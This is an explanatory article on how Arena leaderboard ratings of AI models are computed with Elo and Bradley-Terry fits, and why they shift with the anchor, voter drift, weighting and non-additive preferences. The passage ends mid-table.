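# How arena ratings of AI models depend on the pool of competing models

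## How votes between pairs of models become a rating

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden, and picks the better answer. A statistical fit turns all the votes into one rating per model, and the leaderboard ranks the models by rating. Researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego opened the site in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A model's rating can change even when the model doesn't, because the rating is based entirely on comparisons with other models, and the set of other models keeps changing.

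When the site was still small, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, ranked nine models on 4,700 votes from a single week. The open model Vicuna-13B came first with a rating of 1169, and StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B came last with 858. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) held 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, and Arena also had leaderboards for images, video, search and code. LMArena (2026) claimed more than 5 million monthly users in January, and by October the company was claiming tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. These are the company's own counts, and many visitors never vote. Additions to the leaderboard are easier to check, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists thirteen models that joined the text leaderboard in September 2026.

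### One battle

Suppose a visitor wants help with a cover letter. The site draws two models, sends both the same prompt and shows the two answers side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both until one seems better, and then votes for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The exchange from prompt to vote is called a battle.

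According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote doesn't affect the ranking if it is cast after the models' names appear or in the separate mode where visitors choose two named models themselves. After each vote, the site draws a new pair. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only. The rest may include an unreleased model under a code name. A new public model goes on the leaderboard once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

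The pool is the set of models whose battles enter a rating calculation. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that describes the method, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose to have voters compare answers rather than grade each model on its own, because thousands of strangers will not share one grading scale but can each say which of two answers they like better. Each vote therefore carries information only about a pair of models, not about either model by itself.

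### The Elo update and its trouble with order

For its first months Arena used the Elo system, which chess players have relied on for over 60 years. Elo ratings change after every game. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the two formulas. If models A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected score of A is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

and after the battle A's new rating is

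R(A) + K × (S(A) − E(A)),

where S(A) is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how large the steps are. Chess commonly uses 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

If model A is rated 1200, model B is rated 1100 and K is 32, the formula gives A an expected score of 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points, and B loses the same number. An upset moves the ratings more, so if B wins, A loses 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points, and B gains them.

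Suppose two models, A and B, both start at 1000 and win one battle each. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. A is now a slight favourite, so it loses 17.5 points when B wins the second battle, and it finishes at 998.5 against B's 1001.5. If B wins first instead, A finishes ahead. Favouring the more recent winner is defensible in chess, where a recent win may be a sign that a player has improved, but a language model with fixed weights does not get better or worse between battles.

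Boubdir and colleagues measured how much the order of battles affects ratings by simulating 1,000 battles between two models and reshuffling the same results, so that only the order changed. When one model won 60% of the time, the ratings were stable in any order. When the models were almost evenly matched, their ratings kept crossing within a single run and settled only when the researchers averaged over about 100 orders or more.

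LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, had met the same problem with real votes. It tried adjusting K, then averaged the Elo scores over 1,000 shuffled orders, which steadied the ratings but gave confidence intervals that were too wide. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 announced a switch to a Bradley-Terry model, fitted to all the votes at once. LMSYS argued that Arena has the full history of battles, so it doesn't need a formula that handles one game at a time, and that most of the models stay the same from one battle to the next. To keep to the assumption that models don't change, LMSYS also began to rate separate versions of GPT-4 that it had been counting as one model.

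LMSYS found that the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings. The new fit improved the measure of uncertainty. It also stopped the order of the battles from affecting the ratings, but the other causes of rating changes remained.

### The Bradley-Terry fit

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each competitor a single positive strength π. The probability that A beats B is

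p(A,B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

A model of strength 4 therefore beats a model of strength 2 with odds of two to one, or 67% of the time. To get numbers that look like chess ratings, Arena multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it describes as "purely cosmetic". With strengths written as powers of ten, the conversion is

R = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ π.

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the Elo formula for the expected score, so a gap in points means the same thing under both methods.

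| Gap in points | Odds for the higher-rated model | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 34 | 1.22 to 1 | 55% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The percentages in the table apply to answers of similar style, because Arena's fit also has terms for style. The two small gaps come from the leaderboard of 22 November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, which was 7 points above the second model and 34 above the fifteenth. The top models were so close that the third, at 1,512, would have fallen about ten places if it had lost 18 points. Small changes in rating therefore matter, even though hardly any user would notice the difference in quality they represent.

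How does the fit choose the strengths? It takes the values that make the observed votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives the condition that those values must satisfy, with credit to the statistician Stephen Fienberg: each competitor's expected number of wins must equal the number it actually won. In symbols, for every model i,

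w(i) = Σ n(i,j) × p(i,j), summed over all opponents j,

where w(i) is the number of battles that i won and n(i,j) is the number of battles between i and j. This is the score equation. If a model has won more often than its current strength predicts, the fit raises the strength until the two sides agree, and it does this for all models together. The dates of the battles appear nowhere in the equation, so shuffling them changes nothing.

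*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) calls the same condition the "retrodictive criterion" because the ratings must reproduce past results. However, they only have to reproduce each model's total. A model can do better than predicted against one opponent and worse against another, and the equation still holds if the two errors cancel.

### When the other models do not matter

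Suppose three models, A, B and C, have true strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and each pair meets in 450 battles that turn out exactly as the formula predicts. A beats B 300 times and C 360 times, and B beats C 300 times. If C's rating is set at 1000, A's is 1241 and B's is 1120. Then a fourth model, D, with a strength of 8, joins and fights 450 battles against each of the others.

| Model | Rating | Wins before D joins | Wins after D joins |
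|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1361 | – | 1,060 of 1,350 (79%) |
| A | 1241 | 660 of 900 (73%) | 810 of 1,350 (60%) |
| B | 1120 | 450 of 900 (50%) | 540 of 1,350 (40%) |
| C | 1000 | 240 of 900 (27%) | 290 of 1,350 (21%) |

The win shares of A, B and C all fall, A's by 13 percentage points, but their ratings stay the same. A won 150 of its battles against D, and the old strengths predict 450 × 4/12, which is also 150. Both sides of A's score equation therefore grow by the same amount, so the old strengths still solve it. The same is true for B and C. The ratings would also stay the same if D had not met each of them equally often. If D had met A in 4,500 battles, for example, A would have won 1,500 of them, as the old strengths predict.

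If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, and votes were plentiful and honestly sampled, adding or removing a model would leave the rating differences between the others unchanged. Votes are honestly sampled if whether a battle takes place, and whether its vote counts, does not depend on who wins. They must be plentiful because any finite set of votes contains random variation, and battles with a new opponent add more.

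The win rates that Chiang and colleagues published allow a rough check of the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4 Turbo beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in 68% of their battles, and that version beat Claude 2.1 in 59% of theirs. Multiplying the odds gives a prediction that GPT-4 Turbo should beat Claude 2.1 about 75% of the time. The observed figure was 76%, over 3,053 battles. The prediction is less accurate for a chain with fewer votes, from Llama 2 70B through Llama 2 13B to Mistral 7B. Llama 2 70B should beat Mistral 7B 67% of the time, but the observed figure was 61%, over 369 battles. That gap could be due to chance or to a real failure of the Bradley-Terry model, and it is hard to tell which with a few hundred votes per pair.

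All nine models from May 2023 are still listed on the text leaderboard of November 2026, with Vicuna 13B in 393rd place and the other eight between 415th and 427th. Hundreds of models have joined, but the order of the nine is the same except that Alpaca and OpenAssistant's Pythia model have swapped places. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because more than 300 points separated the first of the nine from the last, and the order can stay the same while the gaps between ratings change.

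### Where the result breaks down

According to Arena's account of its method, the fit arrives at the true strengths, written θ∗, "when such a θ∗ exists". That condition can fail, and so can the ones about votes. Even when they all hold, ratings can change for one other reason.

That last source is the scale's reference point. Doubling every model's strength leaves every win probability unchanged, so the votes determine the gaps between ratings but not whether the leader is rated 1,500 or 2,500. The scale therefore needs an anchor, a model or set of models whose rating is held fixed. Chiang and colleagues set one model's coefficient to zero, and Arena adds 1,000, also by convention. A different anchor can raise or lower a published score without changing the gaps between models.

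A more serious difficulty is that preferences may not fit one number per model. Voters might favour A over B for its code and B over C for its prose, and still prefer C to A. No set of strengths can then get every pair right, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which models were compared and how often. Chiang and colleagues knew that the Bradley-Terry model need not hold exactly, and they showed how to compute valid confidence intervals anyway. They also give more weight to battles between rarely shown pairs, in order to estimate the scores that would result if every pair in the pool had equal influence. When a model joins, the set of pairs changes, and so does the compromise being estimated. Arena promises in its policy that reweighting keeps the scores "unbiased" however often the site shows each model, but they are unbiased only as estimates of a compromise that the current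 pool defines.

Too few votes make ratings unreliable even if the rating model is correct. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) notes that, in the extreme case, a competitor that has won at least once and never lost gets an infinite strength. The fit has a finite solution only if, however the pool is split into two groups, a member of each group has beaten a member of the other at least once. Arena is far from that extreme, but its minimum of 1,000 votes still leaves ratings imprecise. A thousand battles against evenly matched opponents of known strength give a 95% margin of about 22 points either way, more than half the distance between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. Beside each rank, Arena now shows a "rank spread", the range of places that the confidence intervals allow.

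Selection causes a different kind of error, one that more votes do not correct. In December 2023 LMSYS noticed that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 49 points above the June version, 1201 to 1152. The March version had been removed from the site that summer and had never been compared with the models added later, which LMSYS listed as one possible reason for the gap. LMSYS put the March version back into battles, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes. This is evidence against that explanation but does not rule it out. Developers can also introduce selection by testing several variants privately and publishing only the best.

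Finally, the voters and their prompts can change. From March 2026 Arena turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and on 12 May it began to count those votes. According to the changelog, the new battles had longer and harder prompts and more coding. Their votes were also biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had handled the earlier part of the chat. Arena added terms to the fit to account for both biases, and warned that scores might "shift slightly" as it added votes from the preceding months.

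## The reference point of the scale and rating inflation

In December 2023, LMSYS ranked GPT-4 Turbo first in Arena with 1,217 points. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527. We can conclude that the best models improved by 310 points only if the zero of the scale and the size of a point stayed the same over those three years. Votes cannot determine the zero, and they determine the size of a point only as long as voters and prompts stay the same.

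*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al.) treats the scale's lack of a fixed zero as a practical problem for ranking software, because a Bradley-Terry fit has no unique solution without an added constraint. The constraint is a convention, and some choices make the ratings of unchanged models rise or fall whenever the pool changes.

Rating inflation is a rise in ratings that does not reflect a rise in quality. Selection can cause it, for example when a developer publishes only the best of several variants. A drifting scale can cause either inflation or deflation.

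### Three conventions and one newcomer

Suppose three models are rated 1100, 1000 and 900, and a new model joins that is 300 points better than the middle one. If votes are plentiful and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the gaps between the three old models don't change.

One convention fixes the average rating at 1000. On the old scale, the four models would have ratings of 1300, 1100, 1000 and 900, for an average of 1075. To bring the average back to 1000, the fit subtracts 75 points from every model.

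Another convention anchors the scale by fixing the middle model's rating at 1000. The old models' ratings then stay the same, and the new model is rated 1300.

Online Elo sets the level of the ratings indirectly. Every model starts at 1000, and each battle adds to one model's rating exactly as many points as it subtracts from the other's, so the ratings of four models always add up to 4,000. The newcomer starts far too low and wins more often than the formula predicts until it is rated 300 points above the middle model. The only ratings that have the right gaps and add up to 4,000 are 1225, 1025, 925 and 825. The old models again end up 75 points lower, and the newcomer has gained the 225 points they lost.

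Now the weakest model retires and its votes drop out of the calculation. If the four models averaged 1000 before, the remaining three average 1058, so re-centring the average on 1000 lowers each rating by another 58 points. The anchored ratings don't change. In online Elo, the weakest model's 825 points leave the pool with it, and the other models keep their ratings because the gaps between them are already right.

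| Convention | At the start | After the newcomer joins | After the weakest model retires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average held at 1000 | 1100, 1000, 900 | 1225, 1025, 925, 825 | 1167, 967, 867 |
| Middle model held at 1000 | 1100, 1000, 900 | 1300, 1100, 1000, 900 | 1300, 1100, 1000 |
| Online Elo, everyone starts at 1000 | 1100, 1000, 900 | 1225, 1025, 925, 825 | 1225, 1025, 925 |

The model that began at 1000 finishes at 867, 1000 or 925, depending on the convention. Under all three, it is still 100 points below the old leader and 300 below the newcomer, so the predicted win rates are the same. Online Elo in effect centres ratings on an average that still includes retired models.

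Arena's pool improves so quickly that holding its average rating fixed would substantially lower the rating of a model whose strength stayed the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, fitted one set of ratings to about 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 held at 1000. On that scale, the average model in a month's battles rose from 823 to 1067. If they had held the monthly average at 1000 instead, a model as strong as that GPT-4 would have been rated 1177 in the first month and 933 in the last.

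Anchoring the scale on a single model avoids this but makes every score depend on that model's votes. If luck makes the anchor look 10 points stronger than it is, every other model is rated 10 points too low. If the anchor's votes are removed from the calculation, someone has to choose a new anchor and fix its rating at the current estimate, including any error in that estimate.

### Which anchor Arena uses

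Arena's documentation does not specify the reference point that anchors its rating scale. LMArena has published the Python package that it says powers all its leaderboards. The announcement describes the reweighting and confidence intervals but gives no reference point, and neither does Arena's changelog, which records new filters and weights in some detail.

The example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* package shows that the reference point makes a large difference. *Arena-Rank* fits a plain Bradley-Terry model to votes that the company released in July 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1124. In a copy of the public leaderboard from 22 June, in Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a Google model comes first with 1480, which is 356 points higher. The best OpenAI model trails the leader by much closer margins, 45 points in the example and 53 on the public leaderboard, and some difference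 is expected because the votes differ.

The low figures in the example are what average-centring would produce. If a fit starts every model at the same score, and each vote raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, the average stays where it started. Anchoring the scale takes one more line of code. A ranking script for another leaderboard, which Hugging Face hosts, shifts every model's score by the amount needed to put GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1000.

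One forum comment names Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, as Arena's anchor, with a score of 1114. Copies of three different Arena listings support this: on each, Mixtral-8x7B has a score of exactly 1114 and a confidence interval of zero width, which indicates that its score was fixed. On one of the listings it has about 8,600 votes, while Mistral Large, with 8,100, has a margin of 8.6 points either way. The larger Mixtral-8x22B has 1178 points on two of the listings and 1152 on the third.

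The listings are undated, but they rank more than 200 models, and Chen and colleagues counted only 129 up to August 2024. Arena therefore used this anchor at some point after that. It may have changed the anchor since, and readers could not tell from its documentation.

Arena earlier used a different reference point, in effect the average of all the models, because its online Elo code started every model at 1000. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) copies that code from an Arena notebook.

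If Mixtral-8x7B is still the anchor, the leader's score of 1,527 puts it 413 points above a model from 2023, which it should beat about 92% of the time. Mixtral only handles text, so Arena's image and video leaderboards must have some other reference point. An image model's score of 1,300 therefore can't be compared with a chatbot's 1,400.

### Do newcomers take points from older models?

The idea that a stronger model arrives and takes points from older ones is a fair description of a single battle in online Elo, but a poor explanation of what happens to the older models as a group. Many people use it to explain a falling rating, and bryanyzhu's guide describes poor performers as models that "lose points to stronger models".

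In the worked example the newcomer gained 225 points because it started at 1000 when it belonged at 1300. Had it started at 1300, the old models would have lost nothing to it on average, however often it beat them. A weak newcomer that belonged at 700 but also started at 1000 would have *given* each of them 75 points. In general, once the ratings settle, every old model has moved by

(starting rating − deserved rating) / number of models,

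where the count includes the newcomer. In a pool of 100 models, the same newcomer would cost each of the others only 3 points. A long series of newcomers that all deserve more than 1000 can still push the old models down a long way.

The transfer is also slow. Arena's code set K, which scales each rating change, to 4. When the newcomer first battles the middle model, with both rated 1000, it gains 1.4 points on average, so it needs several hundred battles to reach its level.

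In a Bradley-Terry fit, a strong newcomer doesn't take points from the older models, because their existing strengths already predict their losses to it. If every older model's rating falls by the same amount after the newcomer joins, the reference point has moved, while unequal falls involve another cause, such as chance or preferences that don't fit one number per model.

Arena's early record contains a shift of the first sort. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists GPT-4 at 1227 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1130 on 19 June 2023. The GPT-4 score belongs to the March version, because Arena did not switch to the June version until 27 June. By December, the March version of GPT-4 had fallen 26 points to 1201, and the corresponding version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had fallen 24 points to 1106. The gap between them had hardly changed, from 97 points to 95.

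A decline in both models is unlikely to explain that. Between the two dates, the pool grew to more than 40 models and LMSYS replaced online Elo with the Bradley-Terry fit. Stronger new models may have taken points from the old ones before the switch, or the new fit may have set the overall level of the ratings differently. The published figures are consistent with either explanation.

Shifts shared by all the scores can also mislead researchers who compare rating methods. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) describes a pool of eleven models that debate each other, with GPT-4o as the judge. When a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B joined, Bradley-Terry scores moved much more than scores from TrueSkill, a rating system originally built for matching players on Xbox Live. Under TrueSkill, DeepSeek V3 fell from 492.0 to 489.4, and seven of the others moved by 0.4 points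 or less. The paper takes this as evidence that TrueSkill is more stable. To support that claim, it should compare how the gaps between models' scores changed under each method, because a shift shared by all the Bradley-Terry scores would not change any predictions.

### Points that enter and leave in chess

Drifting rating levels have been a problem in chess for decades, because national and international federations run Elo as a permanent exchange of points. A junior might enter at 1000, improve to 1600 over ten years and later retire, taking 600 points that came from other players out of the pool. The remaining players are as strong as before but have fewer points, which is deflation. Ratings inflate when someone enters with too high a rating, loses for a year and quits, because the lost points stay with the other players.

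Federations can put points back by giving new players a larger K than experienced ones. With K at 32 for the newcomer and 16 for everyone else, a newcomer who wins gains twice as many points as the opponent loses. In the worked example, the old models would then settle 43 points lower instead of 75. Federations can also add points directly. In March 2024, FIDE, the international chess federation, raised every standard rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance to 2000, so a player on 1500 moved to 1700.

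Much of this does not apply to Arena. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve the way a junior chess player does, although LMSYS has warned that companies can change a hosted model without notice. Because Arena recalculates all ratings from its whole history at once, it can correct the level of the scale at any time. Unlike a chess federation, it can also bring back an old competitor at its original strength, as it did with the March version of GPT-4.

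In chess, however, the rules define what counts as a win, and researchers can use an engine to check whether the players of one era chose better moves than those of another. On Arena, quality is whatever voters prefer, so if the voters change, researchers have no similar way to compare models from different periods.

### How the size of a point can change

A rating gap of 200 points corresponds to a 76% win rate for the stronger model. Suppose one vote in five becomes a coin toss because voters are in a hurry or can't judge the answers. The stronger model then wins half of those votes and 76% of the rest, or about 71% overall, which corresponds to a fitted gap of 154 points. The gap shrinks even though neither model has changed, and no choice of anchor would prevent this.

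Ties have the same effect. If one vote in five becomes a tie, the 200-point gap also shrinks to 154. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) makes this point about ratings that change after each battle, where a draw counts as both a win and a loss and so pulls the two ratings together.

Random votes shrink large rating gaps proportionally more than small ones. If a fifth of the votes are random, a gap of 100 points becomes 79, a loss of about a fifth, but a gap of 400 becomes 272, a loss of about a third. If the two models 400 points apart are instead connected only by a chain of battles between models 50 points apart, each of the eight steps shrinks to 40 points, for a total of about 320, so the effect of the same noise on the scale depends on which models are paired.

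Voters and prompts can both change the unit. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises Elo-based arenas for ignoring how much voters differ in ability. If a leaderboard attracted less careful voters, its rating gaps would narrow. Easy prompts also narrow the gaps, because two models that differ greatly in mathematics may write equally good birthday greetings. In November 2025, Arena introduced an expert category made up of the hardest 5.5% of prompts and reported that this category separated models more sharply than its broader category of hard prompts.

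Rating gaps should narrow if developers build models that really are more alike, so narrowing alone doesn't show a flaw in the scale. The unit has drifted only if the gap between two *unchanged* models narrows or widens.

Even on a single day, the same score gap can correspond to different win rates for different pairs of models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that those between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. For other pairs of models from the same company, the figure was 1.12.

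### Separating drift from progress

Tracking two or more unchanged models can reveal whether a scale has drifted. These should be open models with fixed weights, or dated versions that a company has promised not to alter. Their published scores show whether the level of the scale has moved, and their win rates against each other show whether the size of a point has changed. The win rates must be calculated separately for each period, because a published Arena score pools recent votes with old ones.

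Take two unchanged models at 1100 and 1000, where the stronger wins 64% of the time.

- If they later stand at 1025 and 925 and the stronger still wins 64%, only the reference point has moved.
- If the win rate has fallen to 61%, and other unchanged pairs have moved towards 50% as well, the unit has shrunk.
- If one model does worse against all its unchanged opponents while their results against each other stay the same, either the company has altered the model or the prompts no longer suit it.
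- If newcomers beat the unchanged models more often than earlier newcomers did, and the unchanged models' own win rates have held steady, the new models are better in the eyes of the voters.

Chen and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind. They kept 106 of the 129 models in Arena's log (33 dated versions and 73 open models) and dropped the other 23 because the model behind each name might have changed. That left 1,260,967 votes between unchanged models. For pairs rated at least 20 points apart, they tracked how often the stronger model won when the voter picked a winner.

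It won 66.7% of the time overall. Its win rate fell during 2023, at one point to 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level, but the early months had few votes and few models. From January to August 2024, when Arena had far more traffic, the win rate showed no trend, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.9 to +1.9 points.

The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of models rose by 1.91 percentage points a month in 2024. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. It also rose among people who had been voting for at least a month, so new voters can't be the whole explanation. Controlling for the language, topic, difficulty and length of the prompts reduced the trend only slightly. Chen and colleagues conclude that voters had become harder to please but kept choosing the same winners.

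They take this as good news for rankings, which depend on relative verdicts, but it is less reassuring for the *gaps* between scores. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while ordinary ties stayed about level. Chen and colleagues counted both kinds of tie as half a win in their fit. Under that rule, if the share of votes with a winner falls from 70% to 56%, roughly what they measured in 2024, the order of the models stays the same but the gap between a typical pair shrinks by a fifth, from about 82 points to 65.

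If Arena treats those votes in the same way, drift in 2024 worked against inflation. A new leader got its votes from stricter voters, so it rose less above the older models than it would have a year earlier. By contrast, the battles that Arena began creating from ordinary chats in March 2026 count only when the voter picks a winner, which tends to widen gaps.

### What the record of top scores shows

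Dated leaderboards and copies of them allow a rough reconstruction of Arena's top score over time, but no single source gives an unbroken history on one scale. For 2026, Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026) includes a copy from 11 February, with a margin of ±10 points on the leader's score.

| Date | Top model | Score | Rating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 1169 | Online Elo |
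| 19 June 2023 | GPT-4 | 1227 | Online Elo |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1217 | Bradley-Terry |
| 22 June 2025 | A Google model | 1480 | Bradley-Terry |
| 11 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1505 | Bradley-Terry |
| 22 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | Bradley-Terry |

The top score can be a poor measure of progress. In the second half of 2023 it fell by 10 points, even though GPT-4 Turbo was clearly ahead of both older versions of GPT-4 on the December leaderboard. The older models' ratings had each dropped by about 25 points, which hid the improvement.

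The score rose by 263 points in the 18 months to June 2025, or about 15 a month, and then by only 47 in the next 17 months, or less than 3 a month. This drop to a fifth of the earlier pace isn't reliable evidence that progress slowed, because Arena changed its method several times around when the rise slowed. The copy from June 2025 lists ranks with style control in a separate column, whereas Arena's fit now includes terms for style. In July 2025 Arena stepped up its filtering of repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and introduced a new way of weighting battles. In January 2026 it rebuilt its data pipeline and warned that scores might change more for models with few votes.

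The same votes can produce slightly different scores. In 2024, eduagarcia reported in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook* that Arena's own code gave slightly different ratings from those on the published leaderboard. The reply confirmed that the data and settings were identical and attributed the difference to numerical error in the fit.

There is good evidence that most of the rise up to August 2024 was real. Chen and colleagues put all the models on one scale, and 80% of the model appearances in August 2024 were by models that rated above every model from May 2023. The drift they found in 2024 would have made such gains look smaller. No similar test exists for the slower rise since June 2025. The new leaders may be only a little better in ways that voters notice, or the scale's unit may have shrunk further as voters grew stricter. Monthly win rates between unchanged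 models from 2025 and 2026 would show which explanation is correct.

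## Why the mix of opponents changes a rating

However strong a new model is, it can change the rating gaps between older models only if its results don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Unlimited votes will not prevent that change.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each win half their battles against each of the others, so all three have the same rating. A fourth model, D, then joins the pool. D also wins half its battles against B and C, but it beats A 76% of the time, perhaps because D is best on the topics where A is weakest. A still wins half its battles against B and C, but if every pair of models counts equally, its new rating is 46 points below B's.

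With equal weights, the score equation requires each model's fitted win probabilities to add up to the same total as its observed win rates. A's observed rates add up to 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.24 = 1.24. The total is 1.50 for B, 1.50 for C and 1.76 for D. B and C have identical results, so they share a rating, and by symmetry A falls as far below them as D rises above them. If that distance is x points, A's equation is

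2 / (1 + 10^(x/400)) + 1 / (1 + 10^(2x/400)) = 1.24,

which gives x = 46.

| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 43.4% |
| A against C | 50% | 43.4% |
| A against D | 24% | 37.1% |
| B against D | 50% | 43.4% |
| B against C | 50% | 50% |

The fit underestimates A's results against B and C and overestimates them against D. The errors cancel in A's total, which is all the score equation requires.

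No four ratings can match the results of all the pairs, so the ratings depend on how much each pair counts, even when voters' preferences stay the same. If the A–D pair counts half as much as the others, A ends up 30 points below B. If it counts twice as much, A is 62 points below, and the gap approaches 100 as that pair's weight keeps growing. If D and its votes are removed, A and B are level again.

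A single opponent like D matters less in a large pool. Among 100 otherwise evenly matched models, one such opponent lowers A's rating by less than 2 points. If ten of the 100 have D's advantage over A, A's rating falls by about 18 points, enough to drop a leading model several places on Arena.

### Transitive but not additive

Preferences are transitive if A usually beats C whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C. They are non-transitive if some of them form a cycle. The example has no cycle, because D beats A and every other pair is even, but it lacks a stronger property, additivity, which requires the gaps between models to add up. If A is 100 points better than B, and B is 100 points better than C, then A must beat C as often as a 200-point lead implies.

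The Bradley-Terry model requires rating gaps to be additive. In the example, D is level with B and B is level with A, so D should be level with A, but the results between D and A correspond to a gap of 200 points. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* gives an equivalent test: for any three competitors, a cycle of wins must be as likely in one direction as in the other. If A, B and D play one battle per pair, the chance that D beats A, A beats B and B beats D is 0.76 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 19%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 6%, so the example fails the test.

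Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Elo* that real games are typically "transitive, not additive", and that this alone can make Elo rank players in the wrong order. In their three-player example, player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. Both probabilities are above one half, so player 1 would ordinarily be considered the best. But when γ is 0.6 and δ is 0.9, player 1's win rates add up to 1.2 and player 2's to 1.3. Player 2 is rated 25 points above player 1, although it loses 60% of their games. With all pairings weighted equally, this reversal happens whenever δ is larger than 3γ − 1.

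Their remedy gives each player a second number, which they call consistency. The log-odds of a win are the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies. A very consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player's results are closer to even against everyone. With this second number, their method puts players 1 and 2 in the right order. They concede that the two numbers are harder to interpret than one Elo rating when the game isn't transitive.

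Additivity can fail for ordinary reasons, such as some people voting at random. Random votes shrink large rating gaps proportionally more than small ones, so the observed gap between models A and C no longer equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. This happens even if every attentive voter agrees with the same simple ranking.

### What weights do to a cycle

In a cycle of three models, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each of them does so 76% of the time, then with equal weights every model's win rates add up to 0.76 + 0.24 = 1, so all three get the same rating. The fit then predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, which is wrong by 26 percentage points each time.

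Suppose instead that the two pairs involving C count double, as they would in an unweighted fit if the site showed C more often. B does well against C, so its weighted total rises to 0.24 + 2 × 0.76 = 1.76 out of a possible 3. A does badly against C and gets 0.76 + 2 × 0.24 = 1.24. C stays in the middle. If A is x points below C and B is x points above it, A's equation is the same as in the first example, so x is again 46. B is therefore rated 92 points above A. The ratings predict that B will beat A 63% of the time, but it wins 24% of those battles.

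| Pairs that count double | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Those with A | 1000 | 954 | 1046 |
| Those with B | 1046 | 1000 | 954 |
| Those with C | 954 | 1046 | 1000 |

Any of the three models can finish first or last. In each row, the model that finishes first is the one that beats the model whose battles count double.

A cycle like this can arise even when voters rank the models consistently on each type of prompt. Suppose the prompts are split equally among code, prose and mathematics, and voters rank the models A > B > C on code, B > C > A on prose and C > A > B on mathematics. Overall, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts.

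Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever the log-odds are not additive, at least two schedules of games lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect all the players. In the cycle above, if the only pairings are A–B and B–C, A finishes 200 points above B and B finishes 200 points above C. If the only pairings are B–C and C–A, B finishes 200 points above C and C finishes 200 points above A, which puts B 400 points above A. Other schedules give a continuous range of possible ratings between such extremes.

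Hamilton and his co-authors also prove that any fixed schedule that connects all the players has exactly one set of final ratings, apart from the choice of zero. This makes it hard to notice that the ratings depend on the mix of battles. If the mix is steady, a leaderboard's ratings will settle and its confidence intervals will narrow as votes arrive, whether or not its models fit on a single scale. The dependence becomes visible only when the mix changes.

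### The ranking part and the cyclic part

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how to separate what one number per competitor can express from what it can't. The method takes the log-odds that one model beats the other in each pair, which can be written as a gap in Elo points. Each model's score is its average gap over the whole pool, counting the gap to itself as zero. The differences between these scores are the ranking part of the win matrix, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

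In the first example, the only gap is D's 200-point lead over A. Averaging over the four models gives D a score of 50, A a score of −50, and B and C scores of zero.

| Pair | Actual gap | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
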